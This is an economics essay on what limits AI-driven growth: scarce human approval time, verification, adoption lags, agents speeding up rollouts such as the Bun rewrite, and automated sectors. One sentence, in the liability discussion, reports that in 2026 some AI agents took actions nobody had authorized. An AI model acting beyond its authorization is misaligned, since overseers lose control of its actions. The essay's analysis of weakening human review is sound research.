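Let H be the number of hours a year that people can spend approving AI's work, and v the number of hours they need to approve each unit of it. A unit is a fixed amount of output, such as $10,000 worth. If nobody uses AI's work without approval, then

AI work ≤ H / v

With H fixed, the amount of AI work can grow only as fast as v falls. If v falls by 10 percent a year, people can approve about 11 percent more work each year (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). The last column of the table shows how long people could spend, after 20 years, approving an amount of work that takes an hour to approve today.

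| Yearly fall in v | Fastest growth of AI work | Approval time after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22 minutes |
| 10% | 11% | 7 minutes |
| 23% | 30% | 19 seconds |

H can also grow, but not for long. If people went from spending a tenth of their working time on approval to spending all of it, H would rise tenfold. At 30 percent growth a year, AI would use up those extra hours in less than nine years.

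### Could people approve more in an hour?

One way to lower v is to make larger decisions. American workers produce roughly $100 worth of output an hour, while a manager who spends ten hours on a $10 million contract approves $1 million worth an hour. This suggests that larger decisions could let people oversee a far larger economy than today's, but only if AI also takes over the detailed checks. Lawyers, engineers and accountants usually spend many hours on those checks before the manager signs, and their hours count towards v too.

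People can also check a sample of the work. Suppose a review costs $100 and catches every serious mistake, and AI makes such mistakes in 1 percent of its work. A review is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $10,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the threshold rises to $100,000. As AI becomes more reliable, a firm has good reason to stop checking routine work and keep its reviewers for decisions that could do great damage.

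The third way is to have AI review AI. If the reviewing system passes 95 percent of the work and refers the rest to people, v falls by a factor of 20. But the two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system makes serious mistakes in 2 percent of its work, and the firm expects the reviewer to catch 90 percent of them, leaving mistakes in 0.2 percent of the work. If the reviewer catches only half because it tends to make the same mistakes, they remain in 1 percent of the work, five times as much as the firm expected.

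These methods may not reduce v to zero. If 1 percent of the work will always need as much human attention as it does today, and the other 99 percent is of little use without that 1 percent, AI work can rise at most a hundredfold. That still allows nearly 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

New firms can escape some of these limits. The Penrose effect limits each firm's growth separately, so if existing firms can grow by at most 10 percent a year and new firms add another 15 percent to output, the economy grows by 25 percent. A new firm also has no old procedures to dismantle. But it doesn't increase the number of people available to approve things. It avoids the approval limit only if it needs less human time per unit of work, for example because its founders designed its accounting so that people check only one tax return in fifty.

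### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their theory, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. So the gap widens between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. They argue this explains why people first adopted AI for conversation, images and short pieces of code, which they can judge within seconds.

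Unlike the simple model, Catalini and colleagues' theory allows firms to use work that nobody has verified. They expect many firms to do so, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. Output could then grow explosively in the official figures while much of it failed to do what people wanted, an outcome they call a "Hollow Economy". A shortage of human attention would then limit the benefits of growth but not its measured rate.

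Catalini and colleagues probably overstate how much depends on verification when they argue that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value people get from AI. If 99 percent of unchecked invoices are correct, a business still gets most of their value. The claim is more convincing where one undetected mistake can outweigh the benefits of many successes, as in bridge design.

They also warn that the supply of expert reviewers could shrink. People usually become experts by doing routine work first, and AI is taking over much of that work. If a profession with 40-year careers stopped hiring beginners, about half its members would retire within 20 years. H would then fall while demand for approval rose. Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice with AI could train people faster, which would offset some of the loss.

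### What one company did when reviewers fell behind

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version.

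The study follows 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold. AI may not have caused all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers at the company in the same months, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

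Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were working, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose only about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Careful human review therefore grew much as the approval model predicts. But the company also let people approve many more changes without comment, and let other changes through with no human review.

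The changes that still got careful review waited longer. At the worst point, a tenth of them took more than 114 hours from the first saved code to merging, compared with about 63 hours before the surge. In 2026 the figure was still around 73 hours.

Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were not unusually likely to follow AI-written code with a repair. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss security holes, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many recent projects. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in code projects started since 2022. The estimate for older projects was 12 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This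 somewhat supports the idea that new firms will find AI easier to use, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

People review AI's code less in public software projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. A person other than the author consistently reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These developers' code already got less review than others' before agents were common, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got approval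 faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

### Did review hold back software releases?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding much more than it increased finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how each pair's activity changed over the next 30 weeks. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

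| Measure of output | Increase with all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests opened | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages of the work that still depend on people, including review. Their model has the same limit as H/v, because AI's output counts only to the extent that people spend time reviewing it.

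But they didn't measure how long reviewers took or how much work was waiting for them, so review may explain only part of the gap. Designing a product, testing it and deciding when it is ready also take human time. The gap may also overstate the loss, because a team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many improvements into each version without publishing more often. Across GitHub, the number of merged pull requests also rose well above its earlier trend, which would be surprising if reviewers were blocking most of the extra work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged output more than doubled even though reviewers couldn't keep up.

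Demirer and colleagues' estimates suggest that the limit set by human effort can rise when AI helps with more stages of the work. They fitted their model to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With their estimated values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people's effort at every later stage stayed the same. Agents have already raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

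Customers' attention could be another bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no rise in total use of newly released apps in the app stores where they could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have had no time to find and try them. If time is the reason, faster review wouldn't help. This limit would matter most for entertainment and other products that take up people's time, and much less for cheaper housing or electricity.

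### Would competition wear approval away?

Unless the law requires a person to make the decision, firms can choose whether to require human approval, and requiring it gives up more output as AI improves. If AI can produce twice as much as people can approve, a firm that insists on approval gives up half its possible output, and if AI can produce a hundred times as much, the firm gives up 99 percent. A firm that checks less can charge lower prices or release products sooner, so its competitors have to check less too or find customers who will pay for the extra care.

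The software company moved in this direction within months, without abolishing human review. Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before. A rule that requires a signature can therefore remain in force while reviewers pay less attention. The rule then limits growth much less than a calculation that assumes careful review would suggest.

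Software suits lighter checking because a company can often reverse a faulty change quickly. A hospital can't reverse an operation, and a builder can't cheaply replace a foundation. In such work, competition would probably reduce human approval much more slowly, even if AI made few mistakes.

Liability could also keep human approval in place. Suppose a review costs $100, and AI has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that does $15,000 of damage. Skipping the review saves $100 but causes $150 of damage on average. A firm liable for only half the damage pays $75 on average, so it skips the review. If the law makes it pay for all the damage, it keeps the review. In 2026, some AI agents took actions that nobody had authorized, which gave firms and governments another reason to keep people in control.

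But firms can be liable for AI's decisions without having a person approve each one. Car insurers pay for accidents without checking every journey, because they have enough records to estimate the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar business to develop around AI, with companies guaranteeing its work. Once insurers could estimate how often an AI system failed, a firm could buy insurance instead of paying people to review the system's decisions. Failure rates would be hardest to estimate for rare disasters and new systems, because there would be few past failures to learn from.

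Human approval seems likely to last longest where mistakes are irreversible, where one failure could affect many firms at once, or where people value a human decision for its own sake. In most other work, people will probably keep reducing how much approval they require as they gain evidence that AI is reliable.

### When is the result a delay, and when is it a cap?

Requiring human approval delays growth rather than capping it if people insist on approval for years and then mostly stop. For example, insurers might need 20 years of records before they would cover AI systems that work without human review. The reinvestment loop could then start 20 years late and still reach the same peak growth rate.

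A steady fall in approval time could either spread growth out or cap it, depending on how much AI could achieve without the limit. If v fell by 10 percent a year and AI could eventually raise output a hundredfold, the gain would take about 44 years to arrive. If AI could otherwise keep output growing by 30 percent a year indefinitely, the same fall in v would cap growth at about 11 percent for as long as people required approval. (In both cases, AI does most of the economy's work, so total output grows about as fast as AI's output.)

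Output has a cap if some necessary work always takes a fixed amount of human attention for each unit of output. The cap could be very high. If 1 percent of the work always needed as much attention as it does now, output could rise at most a hundredfold. If a quarter of the work did, the limit would be fourfold.

Approval can also involve a long wait but little work. Officials might spend only a few hundred hours reviewing an application for a large power station, a tiny amount of human time per dollar invested, but take five years to decide. A shortage of human attention is therefore unlikely to limit the number of such projects, but the five-year wait would still slow the reinvestment loop, like any other lag in building power stations.

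## Can AI agents speed up their own adoption?

AI agents can already do some of the work of adoption, such as rewriting old software, much faster than people can. Other steps depend on someone's consent or on the date a contract ends, and more AI doesn't directly shorten them. So agents could make adoption much faster, but not instant.

### Is slow adoption a sign that AI isn't good enough?

Patel argues in his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that firms would find a capable AI easier to take on than a new employee, so slow adoption shows that AI can't yet do the work. He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy immediately and expects human-level AI to do the same. If Patel is right, the economic effects might arrive suddenly once AI can do the work.

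His main evidence is revenue. People earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages, by his figure, so firms should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could replace them. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $10 billion, a five-thousandth of those wages. This shows that AI was doing little of the world's work, but not whether that was because AI couldn't do the work or because firms hadn't yet adopted it. Revenue also understates how much work AI does if AI costs much less than the people it replaces.

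### What newcomers learn on the job

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, thinks AI is hard to adopt because of how organizations work. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, he describes firms full of unwritten rules and undocumented processes, which people negotiated over the years and nobody designed. Forty-three percent of American workers had used AI at work, but most did so informally to solve their own problems. An agent that read every document in a firm would still miss what nobody had written down. It might find the official spending limit, for example, but not learn that one manager expects a phone call before any large order.

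Patel agrees that most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular firm, but says human newcomers can't find the unwritten rules in the files either and learn them from feedback and mistakes. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that a laboratory can't build a training programme for every such small task, and doesn't need to with human staff. He therefore thinks AI struggles with unwritten rules because it lacks a capability, learning on the job, and that it may need another 5 to 10 years to match people at it.

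Mollick and Patel describe much the same obstacle but give different causes, and the cause affects how quickly the gains could spread. If the problem is that AI can't learn on the job, a technical advance could remove it at thousands of firms at once. But if each firm has to sort out its own procedures first, the gains will come one firm at a time.

A longer version of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay adds that learning from use will probably have diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, and the next thousand would learn less. Firms that adopted later would get an agent that already knew most of what consultants encounter, though it would still have to learn whatever was unique to each firm.

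Some obstacles to adoption have nothing to do with learning. According to Microsoft's summary of a later article in The Economist, Mollick mainly blames IT rules, cautious procedures and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. Even an agent that learns very quickly is of little use to a firm that won't give it access to the files it needs. But firms may be cautious because AI is unreliable, in which case better AI would reduce their caution.

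### Amodei's reply

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei agreed that AI had not reached human level but insisted that adoption lags are real. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Any developer can start using it immediately, yet start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The large company needs approval from its legal and security staff. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to the managers below them, and plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Both kinds of company can buy the same product, so its abilities can't fully explain the difference. But the lag he describes lasts months,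 not decades, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year.

Amodei also said that agents were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer through its screen, and he thought this was holding back their use.

Amodei and Patel disagreed about whether AI has to learn on the job. Amodei said few people complain that coding agents lack experience at their company, because an agent can read the company's code before it starts. Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is written down in it. If he is right, the fast adoption of coding agents is a poor guide to how quickly agents will be adopted for other work.

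Amodei's uncertainty about adoption affects how much computing power Anthropic buys. He suspects AI could match Nobel Prize winners within a year or two, but thinks it might take another one or two years, or at most five, to bring in trillions of dollars. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to commit to them before it knows how much it will earn. If it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending plans are more cautious than those of the largest technology companies. Even the possibility of slow adoption can therefore lead AI companies to build less, which slows the reinvestment loop.

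### How can we tell a lag from a missing capability?

One way to study this is to compare how people use the same AI in different settings. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) does this for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. The last column of the table shows Codex's share of the text each group generated with Codex and ChatGPT.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the text |
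|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Accounts of organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that people would use agents similarly everywhere if use depended only on what the model could do. They attribute the differences to access to files, management's expectations, workers' skills and ways of checking the work. But the groups also have different needs. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes doesn't need an agent, while OpenAI employs many programmers and lets them use as much AI as they like.

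Use also grew quickly within OpenAI, where staff faced few obstacles. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the text that the median employee in a legal role generated with the two tools rose 13-fold, and the median researcher's output rose more than 50-fold. Better tools are the most likely explanation, although employees also needed time to learn them. So obstacles to adoption may explain much of the difference between organizations at any one time, and better technology much of the growth. OpenAI employs four of the six researchers who wrote the paper and paid the other two as contractors.

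An experiment can separate the two causes more cleanly by giving every firm the same AI. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran one with 515 start-ups for *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that all the start-ups received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how companies built around AI organize their work, while the others attended workshops on general business practice.

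The start-ups that studied these cases found 44 percent more uses for AI and completed 12 percent more tasks than the other start-ups. They were also 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, but their demand for labour didn't change. One company rebuilt its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection as a chain of AI modules.

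Revenue rose most among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm probably gained much less than the average. The blog post *The Mapping Problem* adds that the firms reported the data themselves each week, and that the study did not measure the quality of their work.

The experiment shows that adoption can lag even when the technology is good enough, since firms with the same models got different results. The programme lasted only ten weeks, which suggests that the lag can be short. An agent that knew how thousands of other firms used AI could give the same advice in an afternoon. The founder of a small start-up can act on that advice the same day, but a manager in a large company may have to persuade several departments first.

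### Do firms built around AI avoid the lag?

A new firm has no old software to replace and no staff to retrain. If these obstacles are the main reason companies use so little AI, new firms should need far fewer people.

Start-ups built around AI need somewhat fewer workers than other start-ups. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American start-ups of both kinds, matched by age and industry. In the sample from the start-up programme Y Combinator, the AI-based firms had 25 percent fewer employees. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a 12 percent difference in a broader sample. The AI-based firms also had a larger share of engineers and smaller shares of managers and beginners. Investors valued the two kinds of company about equally, so the AI-based firms in the Y Combinator sample were worth about a third more per employee.

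These firms had unusually few obstacles to adoption but still employed three quarters as many people as their peers. That supports Patel's view that the models themselves were the main limit. However, the sample covers start-ups from 2020 to 2024, and firms built around newer agents may need fewer people. Valuations also reflect investors' hopes rather than actual output.

Kim and Koning found that the main saving came from building AI into the product. Meyer, in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, retells their example of FazeShift, whose agents handle each customer's exceptions. The company never had to create a department for this work. If agents can handle such exceptions for each new customer, unwritten rules may be less of an obstacle than Mollick fears.

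New firms could also spread AI by taking customers from old ones, but this takes time. If they start with 1 percent of an industry's sales and their sales grow by 50 percent a year while the industry stays the same size, they need nearly ten years to reach half.

### Which steps of adoption can an agent do?

The table gives a rough judgement of what agents could contribute to each step in an established company.

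| Step | What agents can do | What still needs people or time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding uses | Search the firm's records and suggest ideas from other firms | Managers choose, and staff explain work that nobody has recorded |
| Connecting data | Clean records and write software to link systems | Someone grants access |
| Rewriting old software | Most of the work, if good tests exist | Someone decides what the software should do where tests are missing |
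| Redesigning work | Propose and compare new arrangements | Managers and staff agree to change their jobs |
| Training staff | Teach each person individually | Staff spend time practising |
| Legal review | Find the relevant rules and draft documents | A responsible person accepts the risk |
| Renegotiating contracts | Compare terms and draft offers | The other party agrees, or the old contract runs out |

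Agents are best at the adoption steps that consist of producing text or code. They help less with steps that require someone's consent, such as changing a contract written with human employees in mind.

Better agents could also make some adoption steps unnecessary. A firm wouldn't have to rewrite its existing programs for an agent that could use them through the screen, as an employee does. If the agent took over a whole job, fewer people would need training to work with it.

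AI companies still send engineers to large customers to help them deploy agents. Amodei said Anthropic talks to customers about their rollouts every day and does everything it can to grow faster. Anthropic would have good reason to leave this work to its agents if they could do it alone, so integration apparently still needed people in early 2026. Some of those people may be there mainly to persuade and reassure the customer. A steady rise in the number of customers each engineer can serve would be a sign that agents were taking over the technical part.

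### How agents rewrote Bun in 11 days

The translation of Bun into a new programming language is a striking example of agents speeding up a step. Developers use Bun to run JavaScript code, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used agents to translate it from Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The agents ran on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

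Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. Sumner watched for problems and changed the instructions when the same kind of mistake kept appearing.

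The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would make the agents roughly 33 times as fast. His team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced.

Translating the code took only 11 of the first 66 days, but putting the new version into general use took longer. Anthropic's Claude Code adopted it in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. When Sumner published his account on July 8, the latest public release of Bun was still the old version. Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of security review after the translation, though a version written by hand would have needed careful checking too.

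Few adoption projects suit agents as well as Bun's Rust rewrite. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the software newsletter writer Gergely lists three requirements: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Bun's tests made more than a million checks, and they worked unchanged on the new version because they were written in a language that neither version used.

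The goal of rewriting Bun in Rust was also unusually clear, since the new program had to do what the old one did. An insurer redesigning its claims process has no such test of success. Agents could write missing tests by observing what old software does, but those tests would also preserve its mistakes. The Bun rewrite also didn't require anyone to change jobs or sign a new contract.

The example also shows that agents can lead firms to take on projects they would not have attempted, as well as speed up those already planned. Sumner says that without agents, his team would never have spent a year on the translation and would have kept fixing errors one by one. Other firms may also replace old systems that they would have kept for decades.

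### If agents speed up only some of the steps

Suppose a firm needs ten years to adopt AI fully, and agents can do 60 percent of the work ten times faster. That work then takes 0.6 years instead of 6, while the rest still takes 4, so adoption takes 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't reduce the total below 4 years.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents do a share p of a rollout s times faster, and the steps follow one another, then

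new length = old length × (1 − p + p/s)

The table applies the formula to a ten-year rollout.

| Share agents can do | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.6 years | 4.1 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |

Once agents are ten times faster, widening the range of steps they can do saves more time than making them faster still. Firms can also save time by doing several steps at once, but a rollout can't be shorter than its longest unavoidable wait.

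Speeding up only part of the rollout can greatly raise the growth rate. If a hundredfold gain in output takes 40 years to arrive and output grows at a constant rate, growth is about 12 percent a year. If agents do 60 percent of the rollout ten times faster, the gain arrives in 18.4 years and growth rises to about 28 percent a year, just below the explosive threshold.

The effect is smaller if every round of reinvestment faces the lag. In the earlier model, a loop that could produce 30 percent growth without a lag produces 10.5 to 13 percent with a ten-year lag. Cutting the lag to 4.6 years raises growth to between 15 and 17 percent.

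### If adoption gets faster as AI grows

The agents in this example always work at the same speed. In practice, firms could use more and better agents each year. Suppose that agents start out no faster than people, that the amount of AI doubles every year, and that twice as much AI does its share of the work twice as fast. Agents then finish their part of a rollout in

log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 0.69 × W/A) years

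where W is the number of years their part would take at today's speed, and A is the amount of AI at the start of the rollout, with today's amount equal to 1.

The next table shows how long a rollout takes if it would take ten years today with no growth in AI. In the last column, the steps that agents can't do get 10 percent shorter for each year a firm waits to start, for instance because regulators and managers gain experience.

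| Rollout starts | Agents do everything | Agents do 60%, the rest takes 4 years | Agents do 60%, the rest gets shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.0 years | 6.4 years | 6.4 years |
| In 2 years | 1.5 years | 5.0 years | 4.3 years |
| In 5 years | 0.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| In 10 years | 4 days | 4.0 years | 1.4 years |

If agents can do all the work of adoption, the adoption lag practically disappears within a decade, and slow adoption can only delay growth. If four years of that work always remain for people, the lag settles at four years, however much AI there is. A loop with this lag in every round would grow by 16 to 18 percent a year instead of 30 percent.

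The lag might fade more slowly than this, because doubling the number of agents doesn't always double the speed of the work. Soon after Sumner set his agents to work on all of Bun's files, they began to interfere with one another's changes, and he had to forbid certain commands and divide the agents into four groups.

Faster agents would also bring firms' adoption dates closer together. In the first column, a firm that starts two years after another finishes less than six months after it. In the second, it finishes about eight months later if the human steps come last, but about 21 months later if they come first. As agents improved, a firm's adoption date would depend less on when it started and more on how long its human steps took. Firms that needed little outside consent could then finish at almost the same time, but hospitals, for example, could still finish many years after retailers.

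## Can an automated sector grow explosively while the rest of the economy lags?

An automated sector could double in size every year while most firms were still slow to adopt AI. But it would raise national growth to 30 percent only once it made up more than a quarter of the economy. Computing never came close to that share, because its prices fell about as fast as its output grew. An automated sector might reach a larger share than computing did if it used most of its output to expand itself. In 2026, AI companies were still expanding largely with money from other businesses and from investors.

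### What a small sector adds to growth

A sector adds its share of the economy times its growth rate:

growth of the economy = s × growth of the sector + (1 − s) × growth of the rest

Suppose an automated sector makes up 1 percent of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. In the first year the sector adds 1 percentage point to growth, so the economy grows by about 3 percent. After that, the economy's growth rate depends on the sector's prices.

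If an automated sector's prices keep pace with everyone else's, and its output doubles each year while the rest of the economy grows 2 percent, its value relative to the rest rises by a factor of 2/1.02, or about 1.96, each year. A sector that starts at 1 percent of the economy is worth 1/99 of the rest, so it equals the rest in value after ln 99 / ln 1.96 = 6.8 years. The whole economy's growth passes 30 percent in the seventh year.

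Buyers usually take more of something only if it gets cheaper. With an elasticity of substitution σ, doubling a sector's output relative to everything else divides its relative price by 2<sup>1/σ</sup>. The time it needs to overtake the rest becomes

years = 6.8 / (1 − 1/σ)

With an elasticity of 2, that is about 14 years. With an elasticity of 1, the price falls exactly as fast as the quantity rises, and the sector stays at 1 percent forever. Below 1, the sector earns less the more it produces. The table applies these formulas to the imaginary sector, so its figures are calculations rather than published estimates.

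| Elasticity of substitution | Sector's share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Growth of the economy in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative price holds | 23% | 89% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% | 89% | 21% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.001% | almost 0 | 2.0% |

In the last row, the sector can raise total output by a factor of at most 1/0.99, or about 1 percent, however much it produces. Jones used the same reasoning to conclude that unlimited software would yield a small gain.

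The elasticity may change as AI spreads. An AI system that does a bookkeeper's job is a close substitute for the bookkeeper, so at first the sector could grow quickly by taking over paid work that people now do. Once it had taken over all the work it could do, additional output of the same kind would be worth less and less. The sector's share of the economy might therefore rise from 1 percent to a third and stall there.

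Besiroglu gives a reason to expect strong demand for much longer. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a conversation Patel published, he notes that world output per person averages about $10,000 a year, while some people happily spend millions. He also expects much of the growth to come from new kinds of products, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. If AI mostly invented new products, the prices of what it makes would fall more slowly than if it made more of the existing ones. The many new iPhone apps that almost nobody used are a small sign that new products don't always find buyers.

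### Computing grew enormously but stayed small

Computing is the best historical test of this arithmetic. The hundred-million-fold increase in transistors that Jones cites equals growth of roughly 40 percent a year since the early 1970s. If a sector with 3 percent of output had grown at that rate without its relative price falling, it would have become larger than the rest of the economy in about eleven years.

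Income from computers was roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of US output from 1985 to 2025, according to a chart in Jones's slides. The share has declined since 2000, which Jones and Tonetti take as evidence of a low elasticity.

Farming and manufacturing also became smaller shares of the economy as their productivity rose, which is the counterpart of the cost disease Cowen describes. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) suggests that growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

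This record is weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs. Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. A sector that supplied its own AI workers would not depend on people for such decisions.

Computer prices had been falling, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. The AI boom had raised demand for chips faster than manufacturers could increase supply. Rising prices increase computing's share of the economy for now, but each dollar of investment buys less computing power. One quarter in the middle of a boom is weak evidence of where prices will go once new chip factories open.

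### Could the sector be its own customer?

Falling prices limit the growth of a sector that has to sell to the rest of the economy, but a sector made up of AI, chips, power stations and robots could use much of its output to make more of the same. Robots would build chip factories, the chips would run AI, and the AI would design and operate the robots. If the machines could build a complete copy of themselves in a year, the sector could double every year even if hairdressers and hospitals had no use for its products.

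An automated sector also wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to reorganize. Patel and Erdil imagine fully automated firms that could copy a successful team along with everything it had learned. Such firms could buy from one another from the start.

Statisticians would count the new robots and data centres as investment, so measured output would rise too. But they weight each product by its price, and machines that could only ever make more machines would be worth little. The sector's contribution to growth would therefore still depend on its eventually making something people want.

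Besiroglu roughly estimates how fast such a loop could run. An H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs about $30,000 and performs very roughly as many calculations a second as a human brain. If it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The chip would soon pay for itself, so he concludes that the economy could double in about a year.

The calculation assumes that AI workers can keep charging human wages as their numbers grow. If competition between them cut those wages by 90 percent, the chip would take three to six years to earn back its price, not counting electricity. A closed loop could avoid this problem only if the chip's work helped build another chip within about a year, which depends on factories rather than wages.

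The economist Robin Hanson worked out an early version of the case for such a loop. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts with an economy where people do almost all the work, then lets machines take their place. With his cautious assumptions, growth is

growth = (1% + a × 1.5% + c × 34.7%) / (0.5 − c)

Here a is the weight of human labour in production, and c is the weight of computers, including any that do human jobs. Technology in general improves by 1 percent a year and the population grows by 1.5 percent. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of 34.7 percent a year.

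| Who does the work | a | c | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Mostly machines, but some jobs stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

In Hanson's model, growth rises tenfold when machines replace human labour completely. It stays above 30 percent even if people keep a fifth of labour's original weight in the production formula, because that formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. At the lower elasticities that Jones and Tonetti consider realistic, the remaining human jobs would eventually hold output back much more.

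The result also depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their prices stopped falling, the formula would give 4.3 percent growth even with machines doing all the work, the same as in the economy run by people. In this model, each extra round of machines adds less than the one before, so cheap copies of workers alone wouldn't sustain faster growth.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth never stops accelerating. This sensitivity makes the exact numbers hard to trust, and Hanson relies on the more cautious version.

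In his model, no part of the economy has adoption lags, output can become any kind of capital, and new capital starts producing immediately. An automated sector could come close to those conditions inside its own factories while older firms lagged, but only for things it could make itself.

### What would the sector still need from others?

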